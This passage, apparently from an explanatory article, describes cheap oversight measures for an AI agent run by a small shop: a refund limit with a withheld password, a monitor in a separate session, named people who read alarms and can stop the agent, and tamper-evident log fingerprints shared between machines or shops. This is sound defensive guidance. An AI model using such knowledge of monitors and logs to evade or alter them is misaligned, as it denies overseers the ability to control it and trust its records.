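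The owner can also set a refund limit in the payment software and keep its password. If the shop can't afford a second model, it can at least run the monitor in a new session. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight must be explicitly assigned, so the owner should write down who reads the alarms and who can stop the agent. Otherwise the engineer will probably do both.

Schneier and Kelsey's design includes two inexpensive ways to protect the logs. The first is to read a fingerprint of the log's opening message over the phone, and they estimate that 20 digits would be enough. The shop's owner could adapt this by writing down 20 digits of the latest fingerprint each evening. The second is to have separate machines record each other's fingerprints, so that changing an old entry on one machine would contradict the log on another. Two small shops could do this without seeing each other's customer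 data.

These measures mainly restrain the engineer, but the owner also profits from a cheap agent. Two shops that already exchange fingerprints and aren't competitors could also test each other's agents twice a year.
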